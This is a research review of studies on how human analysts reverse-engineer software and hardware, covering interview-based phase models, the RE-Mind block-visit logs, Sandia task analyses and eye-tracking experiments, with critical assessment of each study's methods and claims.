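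P02V's check also fits the model awkwardly. It is a careful test with a definite result, yet Votipka and colleagues describe it under scanning rather than experimentation. They do say that scanning can rule out hypotheses. The two phases seem to differ in how much code the analyst has in view and how closely they examine it. Analysts do not form all their hypotheses in one phase and test them all in the other.

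### Focused experimentation

When scanning can't answer a specific question, analysts turn to focused experimentation. Thirteen of the sixteen ran the program under conditions they had chosen. P03V had traced how a program used its arguments and believed that it would reach some suspect code only if she gave it two input files with a certain string in the first line. She created the files, ran the program in a debugger and followed it to the suspect code to see what was in memory there.

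Analysts sometimes have to modify a program before they can observe its behavior. P16M had malware that checked whether it was running in a debugger, and he altered the check so that it never detected one. Five analysts modified programs in this way. Others varied the input. Six chose each change by hand, and only one used automatic fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs. P08V said he fuzzes late, once he knows which parts of the program are worth the effort.

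The most convincing test in the study is a comparison with known code. P10B thought that a piece of malware encrypted data with Blowfish, a published algorithm. He downloaded an open-source version and compared its structure with the malware's function. He then ran both on a file of all zeros to check whether the malware used a modified Blowfish. Malware authors sometimes alter standard algorithms, and an altered one would almost certainly produce different output, even from zeros. P10B also uses quicker methods. He said of MD5, another standard algorithm, "You just google the constant and that tells you the algorithm." A constant is enough to suggest a hypothesis, but an author can change an algorithm's steps without changing its constants, and only comparing outputs would reveal that change.

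Five analysts looked for public versions of an algorithm, and eight rewrote the code in a higher-level language and compared results. Votipka and colleagues didn't find this kind of comparison in the literature on ordinary programmers.

Nine analysts read code line by line, either because there was little of it or because running it would have taken too long to set up. P05V wanted to get around security checks that developers had added after Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, reported vulnerabilities. He needed to know exactly what each check did, so he read every line. P09V was working on software from a cheap camera and didn't think emulating the camera was worth the time. Nobody read more than 50 lines this way, but the analysts were summarising jobs of up to several weeks in sessions of about an hour, and could easily have read more the first time.

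P04V ended one of these readings early. He was working on a challenge program, a card game, and came to a function that reset an array he thought might be important. He saw no obvious beacons and only a few instructions, so he started to read them all. He then noticed that the function was filling the array with the numbers 0 to 51, and inferred that the array represented a deck of cards. Another variable, named "hold", took the values 0 to 4, and he recognised "hold" as a poker term. He stopped reading and went back to the calling function.

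P04V didn't test his belief any further, and he seems to have had little reason to. Two independent clues fitted a game he already knew was about cards, and if he was wrong, the calling function would probably have shown it soon. Votipka and colleagues use this episode to illustrate how analysts abandon an experiment when a new beacon invalidates what they believed. The example doesn't fit, because P04V had no earlier belief about the function to give up. He stopped because he had learned enough for his purpose.

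The episode does illustrate the loop in the model. P04V returned to scanning knowing that the array was a deck, and this affected how he read everything else that used it. Similarly, after finding that the checksum ignores the first eight bytes of a record, the analyst of the invented data logger would go back and look for the code that reads those bytes. That code raises further questions, and the analyst keeps alternating between scanning and experiments until they reach their goal. The steps in Bryant's loop last only a few seconds, so one of P03V's experiments would contain many turns of it.

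In the model, analysts take their results back to scanning but not to the overview. P04V's remark about having to abandon a long line of work suggests that analysts occasionally go back further than scanning.

### Why analysts switch from reading to running

Votipka and colleagues found that analysts mostly use static methods in the overview and scanning phases, and dynamic methods for experiments. P05V gave the usual reason, which is that the flow of a complex program is hard to follow by reading, whereas a record of a run shows which code it reached. The researchers list as separate questions which values a variable could have at some point in the program and which value it has there in a particular run. A debugger can show only the value in a particular run.

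Switching between static and dynamic tools takes effort. Fourteen analysts had to carry addresses, instructions and values between them by hand. Four kept both on the screen together. P08V stepped through a program in the debugger while following the same code in the disassembler, and used the disassembler to decide which branch to force next. P15V found the idea of switching "a little daunting" and stayed with the tool already open. Analysts therefore don't always choose the test that would give the strongest evidence. To avoid the work, P09V and P15V both skipped a run that might have corrected them.

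Analysts also have to judge whether a surprising result comes from the program or from the tool. P04V spends most of his time reading decompiled code, although friends tell him it's a mistake because decompilers make errors. He says they are wrong "only in specific ways", which he has learned to spot. When the decompiler shows him an infinite loop that makes no sense, he blames the decompiler, reasoning that programmers rarely do anything very odd. This works for ordinary software but is riskier with malware, whose writers may include odd code on purpose to mislead analysts. Five analysts said they weigh a tool's convenience against its errors and switch to something more exact where errors are common.

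### Five guidelines for tools

Votipka and colleagues drew five guidelines for toolmakers from the interviews. A tool should fit the analyst's current phase. It should take input and show results next to the relevant code, and pass information between static and dynamic views. It should let the analyst choose between a faster method and a more precise one. It should also make code easier to read, partly by letting analysts change names and add notes (14 of the 16 renamed variables, and 14 took notes). The guideline about passing information has the clearest support, because 14 analysts did this by hand.

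In *A Qualitative Evaluation of Reverse Engineering Tool Usability*, Mattei, McLaughlin and colleagues (2022), including Votipka, checked 288 tools against these guidelines. Only 15% of the tools met more than half of the guidelines, and 7% helped the analyst move from one phase to the next. The researchers judged 184 tools useful for the overview but only 53 for scanning, the phase in which the interviewed analysts noticed most of their clues. The ratings came mainly from each tool's documentation, without user trials, so they don't show whether analysts would make fewer mistakes with tools that followed the guidelines.

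### How much the three phases can bear

The overview is the least well-supported part of the model. Votipka and colleagues report that all sixteen analysts began by seeking a high-level view of the program, but they later report that five skip the overview and start with the main function. P03V does so when it's clear "where the actual behavior starts that matters". Both statements can be true if the five were describing what they do on some other programs. Even so, it seems more accurate to say that analysts look for a place to start and skip the overview when they already have a starting place. Participant D in Bryant's study, who went straight to the function that reads the user's text, would fit this description, and the block-by-block logs of the RE-Mind study are also evidence against a general overview.

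The interview may have made the work look more orderly than it was. The interviewer asked participants to open the program as they had when they first investigated it, and the first question on his list was "Where did you start?", which anyone would answer by describing a beginning. Analysts who know how a job ended can also easily put its steps into a logical order, with the broad look first and the decisive experiment last.

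The counts give the number of analysts who mentioned or showed something, and Votipka and colleagues point out that an analyst who didn't mention an idea may not have thought of it. For this reason they made no statistical comparisons, and they don't claim to know how common any practice is among reverse engineers. The count of fifteen out of sixteen for strings and calls is good evidence that experienced analysts rely on them, but the count of five for skipping the overview could easily have been ten if the interviewer had asked everyone about it.

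The interviewer asked how each hypothesis had been tested, but the coding scheme has no category for whether it survived. This is the study's most serious gap for understanding how people revise their beliefs, because the researchers can't report what share of hypotheses the analysts dropped or how long they held the wrong ones. Nobody checked whether the analysts' conclusions were correct, and the results include only failures that participants chose to describe. Because all the participants were experienced, the study can't show whether novices work in a different order or in the same order with worse guesses.

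Mattei and colleagues state that later research has validated Votipka's model, citing a study of hardware reverse engineering among other work. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) did find three phases in every participant, but it was looking for the phases of its own model, which describes how people analyse a netlist, the list of a chip's components and the connections between them. The finding supports Votipka's model only if the two sets of phases correspond. Mattei and colleagues also cite Yong Wong and colleagues' interviews with malware analysts, which only partly agree with Votipka's model.

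Better evidence is hard to get because professionals and their employers guard their methods. In *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students*, Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues (2026) review 36 papers on people doing reverse engineering and class the study by Votipka and colleagues as interviews, not an experiment. They also describe the conditions companies set for their testers to take part in the Aspire project. The researchers could not record screens or use structured questionnaires, and the companies could veto the publication of sensitive details. Managers feared that knowledge of their experts' methods would help their adversaries. By comparison, Votipka and colleagues had unusually good access, with an hour of re-enactment on a shared screen.

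### Malware analysts who run the program first

Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professional malware analysts from 18 companies in May and June 2020. The analysts had six years of experience on average. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the analysts described their usual way of working without demonstrating it on a particular sample. Nineteen of them followed one of five workflows:

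| Aim | Analysts | Usual order of work |
|---|---|---|
| Block known malware | 1 | Extract strings from programs, run suspicious documents, and block the addresses found |
| Describe behaviour, mainly by running | 8 | Run the sample under monitoring, and read the code if the run shows too little |
| Describe behaviour, mainly by reading | 3 | Read the strings and code, and occasionally run the sample |
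| Track attackers' methods across the stages of an attack | 3 | Run the sample, then read the code to find what triggers the next stage |
| Track attackers' methods over time | 4 | Run and read the sample, then imitate it to collect data from the attackers' servers |

Eleven of the nineteen start by running the sample and read the code mainly to explain what the run leaves unclear, which is almost the reverse of the order that Votipka and colleagues found. The two groups differ less than this suggests, because many of these analysts glance at a sample's strings before they run it, as in the overview phase, and seven of Votipka's sixteen ran their programs early too. Yong Wong and colleagues also agree that analysts who reverse-engineer a sample in depth often do so by reading its code.

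The remaining difference probably comes from the questions the analysts were trying to answer. A malware analyst typically wants to know which files a sample changes and which servers it contacts, and a monitored run records both. Most of Votipka's participants were looking for vulnerabilities, so they needed to know what a program could do with input that nobody had tried. Workload also matters. Many of the malware analysts handle five to twenty samples a week, and fifteen of the 21 run each sample for less than five minutes. Votipka and colleagues had asked for an interesting recent program, which would tend to exclude quick routine jobs. They were surprised to find malware analysts and vulnerability hunters working in much the same way, but only five of their participants analysed malware.

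When an analyst starts by running a sample and it does nothing, it may be harmless, or it may have detected that it is being observed. One analyst said he first runs the sample in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and checks whether it behaves as he expects. If it doesn't, he runs it on a physical machine, in case it detected the simulation. If it still does nothing, he unpacks it and reads the code. He abandons the hypothesis that the sample is inactive before the hypothesis that it is malicious, which is sensible given where his samples come from. Sixteen of the analysts use debuggers or altered copies of the malware to get past such detection.

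Another analyst warned that the record of a run also includes normal activity from Windows and Adobe programs, and that people who don't know what normal looks like will mistake it for an attack.

The analyst first has to decide whether a sample is a variant of previously studied malware. Automated systems compare its strings, hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) and behaviour with those of earlier samples, and analysts give matches lower priority. Fourteen of the 21 said that recognising variants is still difficult. Analysts examine supposed variants less thoroughly than new samples, so they are unlikely to notice a mistake.

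## RE-Mind: seventy-two analysts logged block by block

The interviews by Votipka and colleagues show which practices experienced analysts use, but not how common the practices are or whether they save time. In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) tried to measure both. They gave two small programs to 72 people, whom they sorted into 39 novices and 33 experts, and logged which basic block each person had open during 272 hours of work. They suspected that experts, like chess masters who consider only a few good moves, are skilled mainly at ignoring blocks that don't matter, not at reading faster. Experts did ignore more blocks than novices did, but this seems to account for only a small part of the time they saved.

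### Two programs and one readable block

Mantovani and colleagues considered eye tracking, but skilled analysts are rare and live far apart, and few people could keep their heads still in a laboratory for several hours. Instead, they built a website that looked much like IDA Pro, a widely used disassembler. It listed the program's functions, including imported library functions, on the left and showed the control-flow graph of the selected function on the right. Participants could follow cross-references, rename things and write comments, but the site blurred every block except the one under the mouse pointer.

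Participants had no decompiler or debugger and had to read the programs without running them. The site showed the text of a string inside any block that used it, so a participant could read a message by opening the block that prints it. But the researchers had switched off the list of the program's strings, which most analysts in the interview study had looked at first.

After an optional warm-up, each participant worked on two programs that the researchers had written in C and stripped of function names. One function in each program prints "Success!!", and the participant had to describe, in a line or two, what input makes this happen. The researchers also added several functions irrelevant to the answer.

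Test 1 is a server that waits for connections. Each time a client connects, the program starts a new process, adds one to a counter and calls a function that prints the message only if the counter equals three, so the solution is to connect three times. To work this out, an analyst has to recognise the usual sequence of network calls in assembly and understand what happens when a process copies itself.

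Test 2 takes a list of whole numbers and a letter. With "a" it adds up the numbers, with "r" it prints them in reverse, and with "s" it prints the message if the numbers are in order and there are at least four of them. The program stores the numbers in a linked list, a series of records that each hold the address of the next, and the analyst has to recognise this from the instructions that go from one record to the next.

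The two programs have 155 basic blocks in total. Mantovani and colleagues count 94 on the path to the solution, although their counts for the individual functions add up to 87. An analyst could therefore ignore at least 61 blocks, about two in five, and still get the right answer.

The researchers invited students who had taken a course in reverse engineering or binary analysis at one of three universities, and players from nine leading teams in hacking contests. Of the 95 people who responded, 72 solved both programs. The analysis covers only those 72, so it excludes anyone who held on to a wrong belief until they gave up.

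### Who counted as an expert

Mantovani and colleagues used speed to separate experts from novices because they didn't want to rely only on reputation or on self-ratings, which people adjust to what they think the researcher expects. They asked each participant whether they reverse-engineered programs never, sometimes, often or usually. The slowest participant who answered "often" or "usually" needed 172 minutes for the two programs, and this time became the cut-off. Anyone faster counted as an expert, whatever they had answered, and anyone slower counted as a novice.

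The researchers sorted people into experts and novices by how long they took, so no novice could be faster than any expert. Experts averaged 92 minutes and novices 340. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the sorting almost guaranteed that. Answers to the question about frequency are better evidence that experience matters. People who answered "never" averaged 301 minutes, those who answered "sometimes" 233, those who answered "often" 86, and the three who answered "usually" 40.

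The circularity also affects the visit counts. Experts made 1,368 block visits on average over the two programs, including repeats, and novices made 4,326. Novices made more visits mainly because they worked for longer, which is also why they were classed as novices. Dividing each group's average visits by its average time gives about 15 visits a minute for experts and 13 for novices, so the larger total doesn't show that novices kept going back over the same code.

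The expert and novice labels mean little near the cut-off. One expert finished in 171 minutes after 2,115 visits, and one novice in 178 minutes after 1,618 visits.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by letting their 48 participants classify themselves as experts or novices. On two larger programs, the two groups spent similar amounts of time and returned to each function about equally often (9.5 times for experts, 9.9 for novices), but the experts' written explanations earned more points on a checklist. These participants had a decompiler, and a language model for one of the two programs. They could stop whenever they felt finished, whereas those in RE-Mind had to find the answer. Less skilled analysts may take longer when they have to find a correct answer, but stop with a weaker understanding when they don't.

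The findings should also be read with caution because Mantovani and colleagues tested dozens of hypotheses on the same 72 people. They corrected for this by accepting only p-values below 0.0012, and they describe their results as "promising theories" that others still have to validate.

### Routes through the functions

Participants who went forward started at main, the function where a C program begins, and followed the calls from there. Those who went backward began by looking for the call that prints the success message, then followed cross-references towards main. A few people went through the functions one at a time regardless of how they connect, an approach the researchers call sequential exploration.

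Mantovani and colleagues also recorded whether people followed one chain of calls to its end before trying another (depth-first) or looked at all the functions that a function calls before going deeper (breadth-first). They classified a person as depth-first or breadth-first if that person used one strategy at least 50% more often than the other, and as mixed otherwise.

| Way of exploring | Novices, Test 1 | Experts, Test 1 | Novices, Test 2 | Experts, Test 2 |
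|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 33 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Backward | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Sequential | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Depth-first | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Breadth-first | 11 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Mixed | 28 | 23 | 22 | 15 |

None of these choices was reliably associated with a shorter time. The researchers' comparisons gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.20. For example, the six experts who worked backward on Test 1 took between 27 and 162 minutes on the two programs together, which is nearly the whole range of the expert group.

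The clearest contrast in the table is that no expert explored sequentially, while a minority of beginners did. This makes sense, because someone who opens functions without regard to their connections isn't using what they have learned to decide what to open next.

Mantovani and colleagues claim more than these counts support when they write that beginners tend to explore "horizontally" and skilled analysts vertically, and that experts mix forward and backward movement. Only two experts in Test 1 and six in Test 2 were mostly depth-first, and about four in five went forward. RE-Mind reports no test of whether beginners and experts differ in these proportions.

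Later papers have repeated the stronger version. Basque and colleagues cite RE-Mind for the claim that depth-first exploration is effective, which the comparison of times doesn't support. Brown and colleagues describe its experts as moving both forward and backward from main. Their survey also covers Vessey's work on debugging source code, in which novices sometimes went depth-first and experts did not, the reverse of the pattern in RE-Mind. The conflict looks less serious because few people in RE-Mind went depth-first. Test 1 has six functions and Test 2 fourteen, so there was little depth to explore.

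The analysts in RE-Mind had no list of strings, so they probably explored backward less often than analysts do in ordinary work. Without that list, the analyst in the invented data logger example would have had to find the error message another way, such as by checking each call to a printing function.

Screen layout also influenced the order in which people read blocks. At a branch, where the program can continue in either of two blocks, experts first opened the one nearer on the screen in 87% of cases, and novices in 88%. This habit had no detectable effect on their speed, but it makes it harder to infer what analysts believe from the order in which they open blocks, since much of that order depends on where the tool drew the blocks.

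### Blocks left unopened and blocks dismissed at a glance

The differences between the groups are larger at the level of single blocks:

| Measure over both programs | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks never opened (median, out of 155) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks opened only once (average) | 28% | 10% |
| Blocks opened only once, for under two seconds (average) | 22% | 7% |
| Blocks opened several times, with the first visit the longest (median) | 14.8% | 9.6% |
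| Visits to blocks, counting repeats (average) | 1,368 | 4,326 |

Six novices but no experts opened every block. The blocks that experts left unopened are some of the study's best evidence that they rule out code without reading it. Mantovani and colleagues also compared the time each group spent on each block of Test 1. Experts mostly read the first blocks of an irrelevant function and then returned to the path that mattered, while novices had to go through the rest of the function before realizing they didn't need it.

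The eleven fastest experts finished both programs within 48 minutes, and each left at least 23 blocks unopened. Of the six experts who left four or fewer blocks unopened, five took about two hours or longer.

But the log ends when a participant submits an answer, so an analyst who comes across the solution early leaves a lot of code unopened without having judged it. Some of the skipping is therefore a result of finishing quickly, not a cause of it. Experts also had to look at a good deal of code to rule it out, and the median expert opened at least 37 of the 61 blocks they could have ignored.

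Mantovani and colleagues count a block as dismissed if the participant opened it once, for less than two seconds, and never returned. They exclude visits of under half a second because the mouse pointer may only have been passing over the block. Two seconds is enough to see that a block prints an error message, since the site displays the text. Two of the irrelevant functions in Test 1 only handle errors. In Brooks's terms, the analyst sees a beacon and immediately binds a hypothesis to the block. Such a dismissal also resembles what Klein calls recognition, because the analyst does no further checking.

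This definition counts only dismissals that the analyst never reversed. If someone dismissed a block in one second and reopened it an hour later because their theory of the program had failed, the block isn't counted. We therefore can't use the 22% figure to work out how often experts' snap judgements were right. The reversed dismissals would be the most useful for studying how analysts revise beliefs, but they are mixed in with all the other repeat visits.

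Both experts and novices usually glanced at a block, moved on, and came back later to read it properly. The typical first visit lasted about 1.5 seconds for experts and 1.3 seconds for novices, which is not a significant difference. The total time per block was about 16 seconds for experts and 73 for novices. The number of blocks that someone skimmed first and studied later was unrelated to their speed.

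Experts opened roughly two blocks in five only once or read them longest on the first visit, compared with one in five for novices. Mantovani and colleagues assume that people understand a block during their longest visit to it, and conclude that experts tend to understand code fully the first time they read it. That conclusion seems too strong, because experts read many of the other blocks longest when they came back to them.

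Revisiting code is not in itself a sign of weakness, since a reader who follows a call into another function has to return to the block that made the call. Skilled analysts also return often in other settings. In *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), typically 77% to 86% of the top human analysts' function views were returns to a function they had already opened.

### Where the novices lost their time

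Experts and novices spent similar shares of their time on irrelevant code, which suggests that experts were not faster mainly because they ignored it. In Test 2, experts spent 8.3% of their time in the five functions irrelevant to the answer, and novices 8.6%. In Test 1, the shares were 13.1% for experts and 12.5% for novices.

Mantovani and colleagues were surprised by this. They suggest that novices were so slow on the difficult code that their share of time on the irrelevant code looks small by comparison. This is plausible, but it also means that the irrelevant functions explain little of the gap between novices and experts. By median times, novices took about 153 minutes longer than experts on Test 2, and only about 13 of those extra minutes were spent in irrelevant functions. Irrelevant blocks inside the relevant functions, such as error-handling branches, would add something to the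 13 minutes, but there were only 13 such blocks, compared with 58 relevant ones. Most of the experts' advantage came from understanding the relevant code sooner, the skill the researchers had expected to matter less.

The experts' advantage varied by function. Novices took 2.7 times as long as experts on the function that checks whether the list is in order, and 4.8 times as long on the one that checks whether the input consists of whole numbers. Mantovani and colleagues think that experts have seen this kind of input check so often that they recognise it easily. The experts still spent almost five minutes on it, so they seem to have done some checking as well.

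The number of instructions in a block correlated only weakly with how long people spent on it (0.29 to 0.37). Both groups spent the most time on blocks that prepare the values passed to another function, probably because they stopped to work out what those values were.

Twenty blocks were among the slowest for several novices but not for experts. Most were short, and ten had only three instructions. Six contained uncommon instructions, and seven worked with data structures in memory, so the reader had to picture how the program had arranged its data. Bryant argued that his less successful participants lacked the knowledge to form hypotheses. These blocks fit that explanation fairly well, since a novice who doesn't know what an instruction does will struggle to form a hypothesis about even a short block.

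### Do analysts begin with an overview?

In the model Votipka and colleagues drew from their interviews, analysts begin with an overview of the program. Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues describe a similar habit among people reading source code in *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (2006). They tracked the eyes of five graduate students looking for one planted mistake in each of six C programs. The students had looked at 72.8% of the lines after 30% of their time, and then concentrated on particular parts. Those who cut this first scan short tended to take longer to find the mistake, in some cases two and a half times the average, though this result comes from only 27 usable sessions.

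Mantovani and colleagues applied the same measure to their logs, checking which analysts had opened 70% of the blocks after 30% of their time. 36% of the experts had done so, compared with 69.4% of the novices. At that point the average expert had opened 48.2% of all blocks and 53.4% of the relevant ones. In Test 2, the five fastest experts opened new blocks at a fairly steady pace, without an initial survey.

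The researchers suggest that a survey may help in a large program but not in a small one. This doesn't fit the comparison very well, because the students in the study by Uwano and colleagues scanned programs of only 12 to 23 lines, while the RE-Mind programs had 146 and 207 lines of source code. The difference between the tasks seems a better explanation. A reviewer who knows that a program contains exactly one mistake has good reason to look at every line, but an analyst searching for the way to one message doesn't.

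Mantovani and colleagues also concede that the blurred display may have discouraged surveying, and it probably did to some extent. But most of the novices opened plenty of blocks early on despite the same blur. The display could still have held back experts in particular, if they are used to taking in a whole function at a glance. The researchers can't check this, because their site couldn't record which block a person was reading without the blur.

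Part of the gap between novices and experts comes from how it is measured. For the average novice, 30% of the session is about 100 minutes, which is longer than the average expert's entire session, so most novices had very likely seen 70% of the 155 blocks by then. Experts opened fewer blocks in total, which makes the 70% threshold harder to reach. The five fastest experts in Test 2 finished after opening between 60% and 80% of its blocks, so some of them may never have reached 70%.

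The average expert did not skim most of the code before studying any of it closely. But analysts in the interview study got their overviews by listing strings and calls or by running the program, not by skimming code. Participants in RE-Mind could not run the program or list its strings and calls, though they did have a list of imported functions next to the code. Reading that list required no click, so the log did not record it, and an expert could have gotten an overview this way within the first minute. The logs are therefore evidence against an initial overview by skimming, but provide almost no evidence about whether experts got one by reading the list.

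Some experts did skim the code, including the one Mantovani and colleagues present as the fastest in Test 1. This expert left main after a few minutes, looked around the rest of the program and then returned. They spent nine minutes on irrelevant code. Another expert, of average speed, worked backward from the success message and spent only four minutes on irrelevant code, but took longer overall.

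*A Cognitive Approach to Improving Binary Reverse Engineering with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) still lists reliance on an overview among the common findings of research on binaries, and this is probably right for most real programs. The participants in RE-Mind had few functions to choose between and already knew which message they were looking for, so they needed less help deciding where to start. Mantovani and colleagues expect more surveying in larger programs, but nobody could skim 70% of the blocks in a program with thousands of functions in an afternoon, so analysts would have to survey it from lists instead.

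## Eye-tracking and task-analysis studies

The RE-Mind logs record which blocks an analyst skipped, but not what the analyst believed about them. Other researchers have tried to learn what analysts believe by having them talk as they work, tracking their eyes, or both. Several of these studies come from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. One is a task analysis, which breaks a job down into the goals, steps and information it requires.

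### Twelve analysts and a locked device

Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad (2022), in *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, gave twelve analysts from one large company two hours to find a flaw in a small program. All had at least two years' experience. They used IDA Pro and its decompiler and could search the web, but they couldn't run the program. They thought aloud throughout.

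According to a readme file, the program unlocked a device if the user's password gave root privileges (full control of the system) or if the last password check was recent enough. The analysts had to find out whether someone could bypass these checks. It was possible, because the device unlocked whenever someone started the program with more than five arguments (the values typed after a program's name).

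Four analysts found the flaw, taking 57 to 93 minutes. All four had ten years' experience or less, and the four analysts with more than ten years all missed it, though this could easily be chance in such a small group. Nyre-Yu and colleagues think familiarity with the program's operating system mattered. They don't report how the successful analysts' reasoning differed from the others'.

So many analysts may have failed partly because they took their goals from the readme. All twelve tried to work out how the password check and the time limit worked, and ten tried to understand how the program handled privileges. These were the only goals that most of them shared, and all three come from the readme's description of how the device is supposed to unlock. The flaw was a route that the readme didn't mention. Eleven analysts went back to the readme at least once, and three went back six times.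 The readme probably helped them interpret the code but also kept their hypotheses on the wrong checks, though an analyst could notice the argument count while studying the password check.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues sorted what the analysts said and did into seven kinds of activity:

| Activity | Times coded |
|---|---|
| Gathering knowledge and information | 574 |
| Forming a hypothesis | 263 |
| Choosing a strategy | 253 |
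| Annotating the binary | 176 |
| Testing a hypothesis or assessing information | 145 |
| Stating a goal | 140 |
| Reviewing earlier findings | 70 |

Unlike Bryant's scheme, this one has a category for testing. The analysts formed hypotheses almost twice as often as they tested them, and the real gap is larger because the testing category also includes assessing information unrelated to any hypothesis. They may have left many hypotheses untested. But eleven of the twelve said they would have run the program or used a debugger to answer some of their questions, so the study's rules probably prevented some tests. Like the categories in Votipka's study, these don't show whether a hypothesis passed its test.

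Hypothesizing became the most common activity, at 28–40%, when the researchers counted only statements connected with the three shared goals. They acknowledge that finding those statements by looking for hypotheses first may have inflated this figure. Three coders agreed on every label by discussion, so the study did not measure how well other people could apply the categories.

### Do analysts work in phases?

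Nyre-Yu and colleagues found no common order in these activities. Their analysts often returned to earlier ones, and the researchers concluded that static analysis doesn't divide into clear phases. Votipka and colleagues drew three phases from their interviews, but those phases could take hours or days, whereas Nyre-Yu's analysts switched between the seven categories roughly twice a minute. The program in Nyre-Yu's study was also small and came with a readme, so, like those in RE-Mind, it needed little overview. The methods probably explain part of the disagreement too, since people who re-enact a finished job can leave out the backtracking, which Nyre-Yu's analysts couldn't do.

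*Understanding Vulnerability Discovery in Expert and Novice Binary Analysts' Behavior*, a report of work in progress, does describe phases. The researchers asked novices and experts to read binary programs and identify possible vulnerabilities or other points of interest. They found three phases that they call "dynamically interconnected": open exploration, guided exploration and targeted search. This is compatible with the switching that Nyre-Yu and colleagues observed.

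Open exploration corresponds fairly well to the overview in Votipka's model, and guided exploration to scanning. Targeted search matches focused experimentation less well, because Votipka's analysts mostly experimented by running the program, while these participants could only read. Their targeted search may have been closer to what P02V did when he checked all four paths through a function, which Votipka and colleagues count as scanning. An analyst can also search for something specific without testing any belief about it.

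The novices in this study focused on common vulnerabilities, while the experts considered a wider range. This fits Bryant's argument that analysts need knowledge to form hypotheses, since a novice is unlikely to look for a kind of flaw they have never seen. The novices also had higher gaze entropy, meaning that their eyes moved over the screen less predictably. They may have been searching without a clear idea of what to look for, but quickly checking many ideas could produce the same pattern. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

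### Precise hints, vague hints and variable names

Eye tracking is most informative when researchers control exactly what is on the screen. For *Effects of Precise and Imprecise Value-Set Analysis Information on Manual Code Analysis*, Matzen, Leger and Reedy (2021) wrote 24 short C snippets that resembled decompiler output. Each snippet moved public and sensitive information through memory and printed one value. Participants judged whether the snippet would always, sometimes or never print sensitive information.

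Some snippets came with the results of value-set analysis, an automatic estimate of the values each variable and memory location could hold. The precise version always revealed the answer. The imprecise version included impossible values along with the correct ones, and was never enough to determine the answer. All twenty participants worked at Sandia. Eleven had eight to twenty years' experience with C and had done reverse engineering, and the other nine had much less experience.

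People were faster and more accurate with precise information, as the researchers had predicted. Imprecise information also made people more accurate than no information, but it slowed them down. The researchers had expected it to be useless or harmful. Matzen and colleagues think participants did better with it because they spent longer working through the code. The evidence for this gain in accuracy is weak (p = 0.04 on a one-tailed test). Without any information, the experienced participants were more accurate than the others, but this difference disappeared with either kind of information.

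The fifteen participants with usable gaze data directed about 37% of their fixations at the precise information and 18% at the imprecise information. At least one looked at the precise information and the final print statement, then answered without reading the rest of the code. The researchers couldn't have detected this shortcut from the answers alone. Someone who took it formed a correct belief about what the snippet prints, but had very little idea how the code worked.

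The answers show how hard it is to infer beliefs from a forced choice. When the correct answer was "always" or "never", participants made 69 mistakes, 58 of them by answering "sometimes". Matzen and colleagues suspect that people chose "sometimes" when they were unsure, and recommend adding an option for uncertainty to future studies. Without that option, we can't distinguish participants who believed that the result depended on a condition from those who had no firm belief.

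Half of the snippets used meaningful variable names and half used names like those a decompiler assigns. The type of name made no difference to accuracy (81.4% with uninformative names, 81.2% with meaningful ones). A later Sandia project did find an effect. Stites, Matzen and colleagues ran three studies with tasks such as identifying functions and detecting bugs (*Using Eye-Tracking to Quantify Reverse Engineering Expertise*, 2023). They varied the names, the complexity of the code and how they displayed it. In one display, the window of readable code followed the person's gaze, much as the readable block in RE-Mind followed the mouse.

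The project's summary reports clear benefits from meaningful names but doesn't give their size. The two results are compatible, because a name helps only if it is relevant to the question. In one snippet from the earlier study, the variables have names like "note" and "delivery", which don't indicate whether the memory holds sensitive information. The earlier study also divided the two kinds of names unevenly among types of problems, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the names.

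Stites and colleagues also found that experience affected how people looked at the code, both overall and on particular lines. Other studies suggest the direction of such effects is hard to predict. For *Using Eye-Tracking Data to Compare Differences in Code Comprehension and Code Perceptions* (2021), Jessup, Willis and colleagues had ten professional programmers and ten students read two Java programs of roughly 270 lines each. The researchers expected the professionals to need fewer fixations, but the professionals made significantly more. The average length of a fixation didn't differ between the groups. The students already had five to seven years of programming experience, so they were hardly novices.

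*A psycholinguistic analysis of eye-movement patterns while troubleshooting Python source code* (Dempsey, Tsiola and colleagues, 2022), a Sandia-funded study with Stites among its researchers, tested thirty people on 21 Python functions. Participants judged whether each function was correct, would give the wrong result or would crash, and said how confident they were. On the correct functions, people who looked longer at the code early on tended to be more confident, although long looks are often taken as a sign of difficulty or doubt. SR Research, which made the eye tracker, summarizes the 2025 journal version in *Eye-Movement Indices of Reading While Debugging Python Source Code*. According to that summary, people looked longer at code that would give a wrong result, but reread less when an error would make the function crash.

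### Gaze and speech in a circuit puzzle

The most careful comparison of gaze with speech comes from hardware reverse engineering, in which analysts work out what a chip does from its netlist. For *I see an IC*, Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) recruited 41 people at a university, 28 of them with a background in electrical or computer engineering. Participants solved six puzzles, each showing a circuit diagram with three switches on the left and light bulbs or danger signs on the right. They had to set the switches so that current reached every bulb but no danger sign.

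Logic gates, which combine signals according to fixed rules, connected the switches to the outputs. Two of the puzzles contained a disguised gate. A camouflaged gate appeared as an ink blot, so its function was unknown. A covert gate looked like one ordinary type but behaved like another.

Twenty people thought aloud while they solved the puzzles. The other 21 worked in silence and then commented on a replay that showed where they had looked.

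The tracker was precise enough to tell which gate a person was looking at. Camouflaged gates drew a lot of attention, even in a puzzle that people could solve without knowing what the camouflaged gate did. In another puzzle, the path leading to the bulb was enough to determine all three switches. During the first twenty seconds, people who began at the bulb spent an average of 1.44 seconds on each element along that path and 0.52 seconds on each of the others. People who began at the danger sign spent an average of 0.99 seconds on each element of the bulb's path and 0.65 seconds on each element of the danger sign's path.

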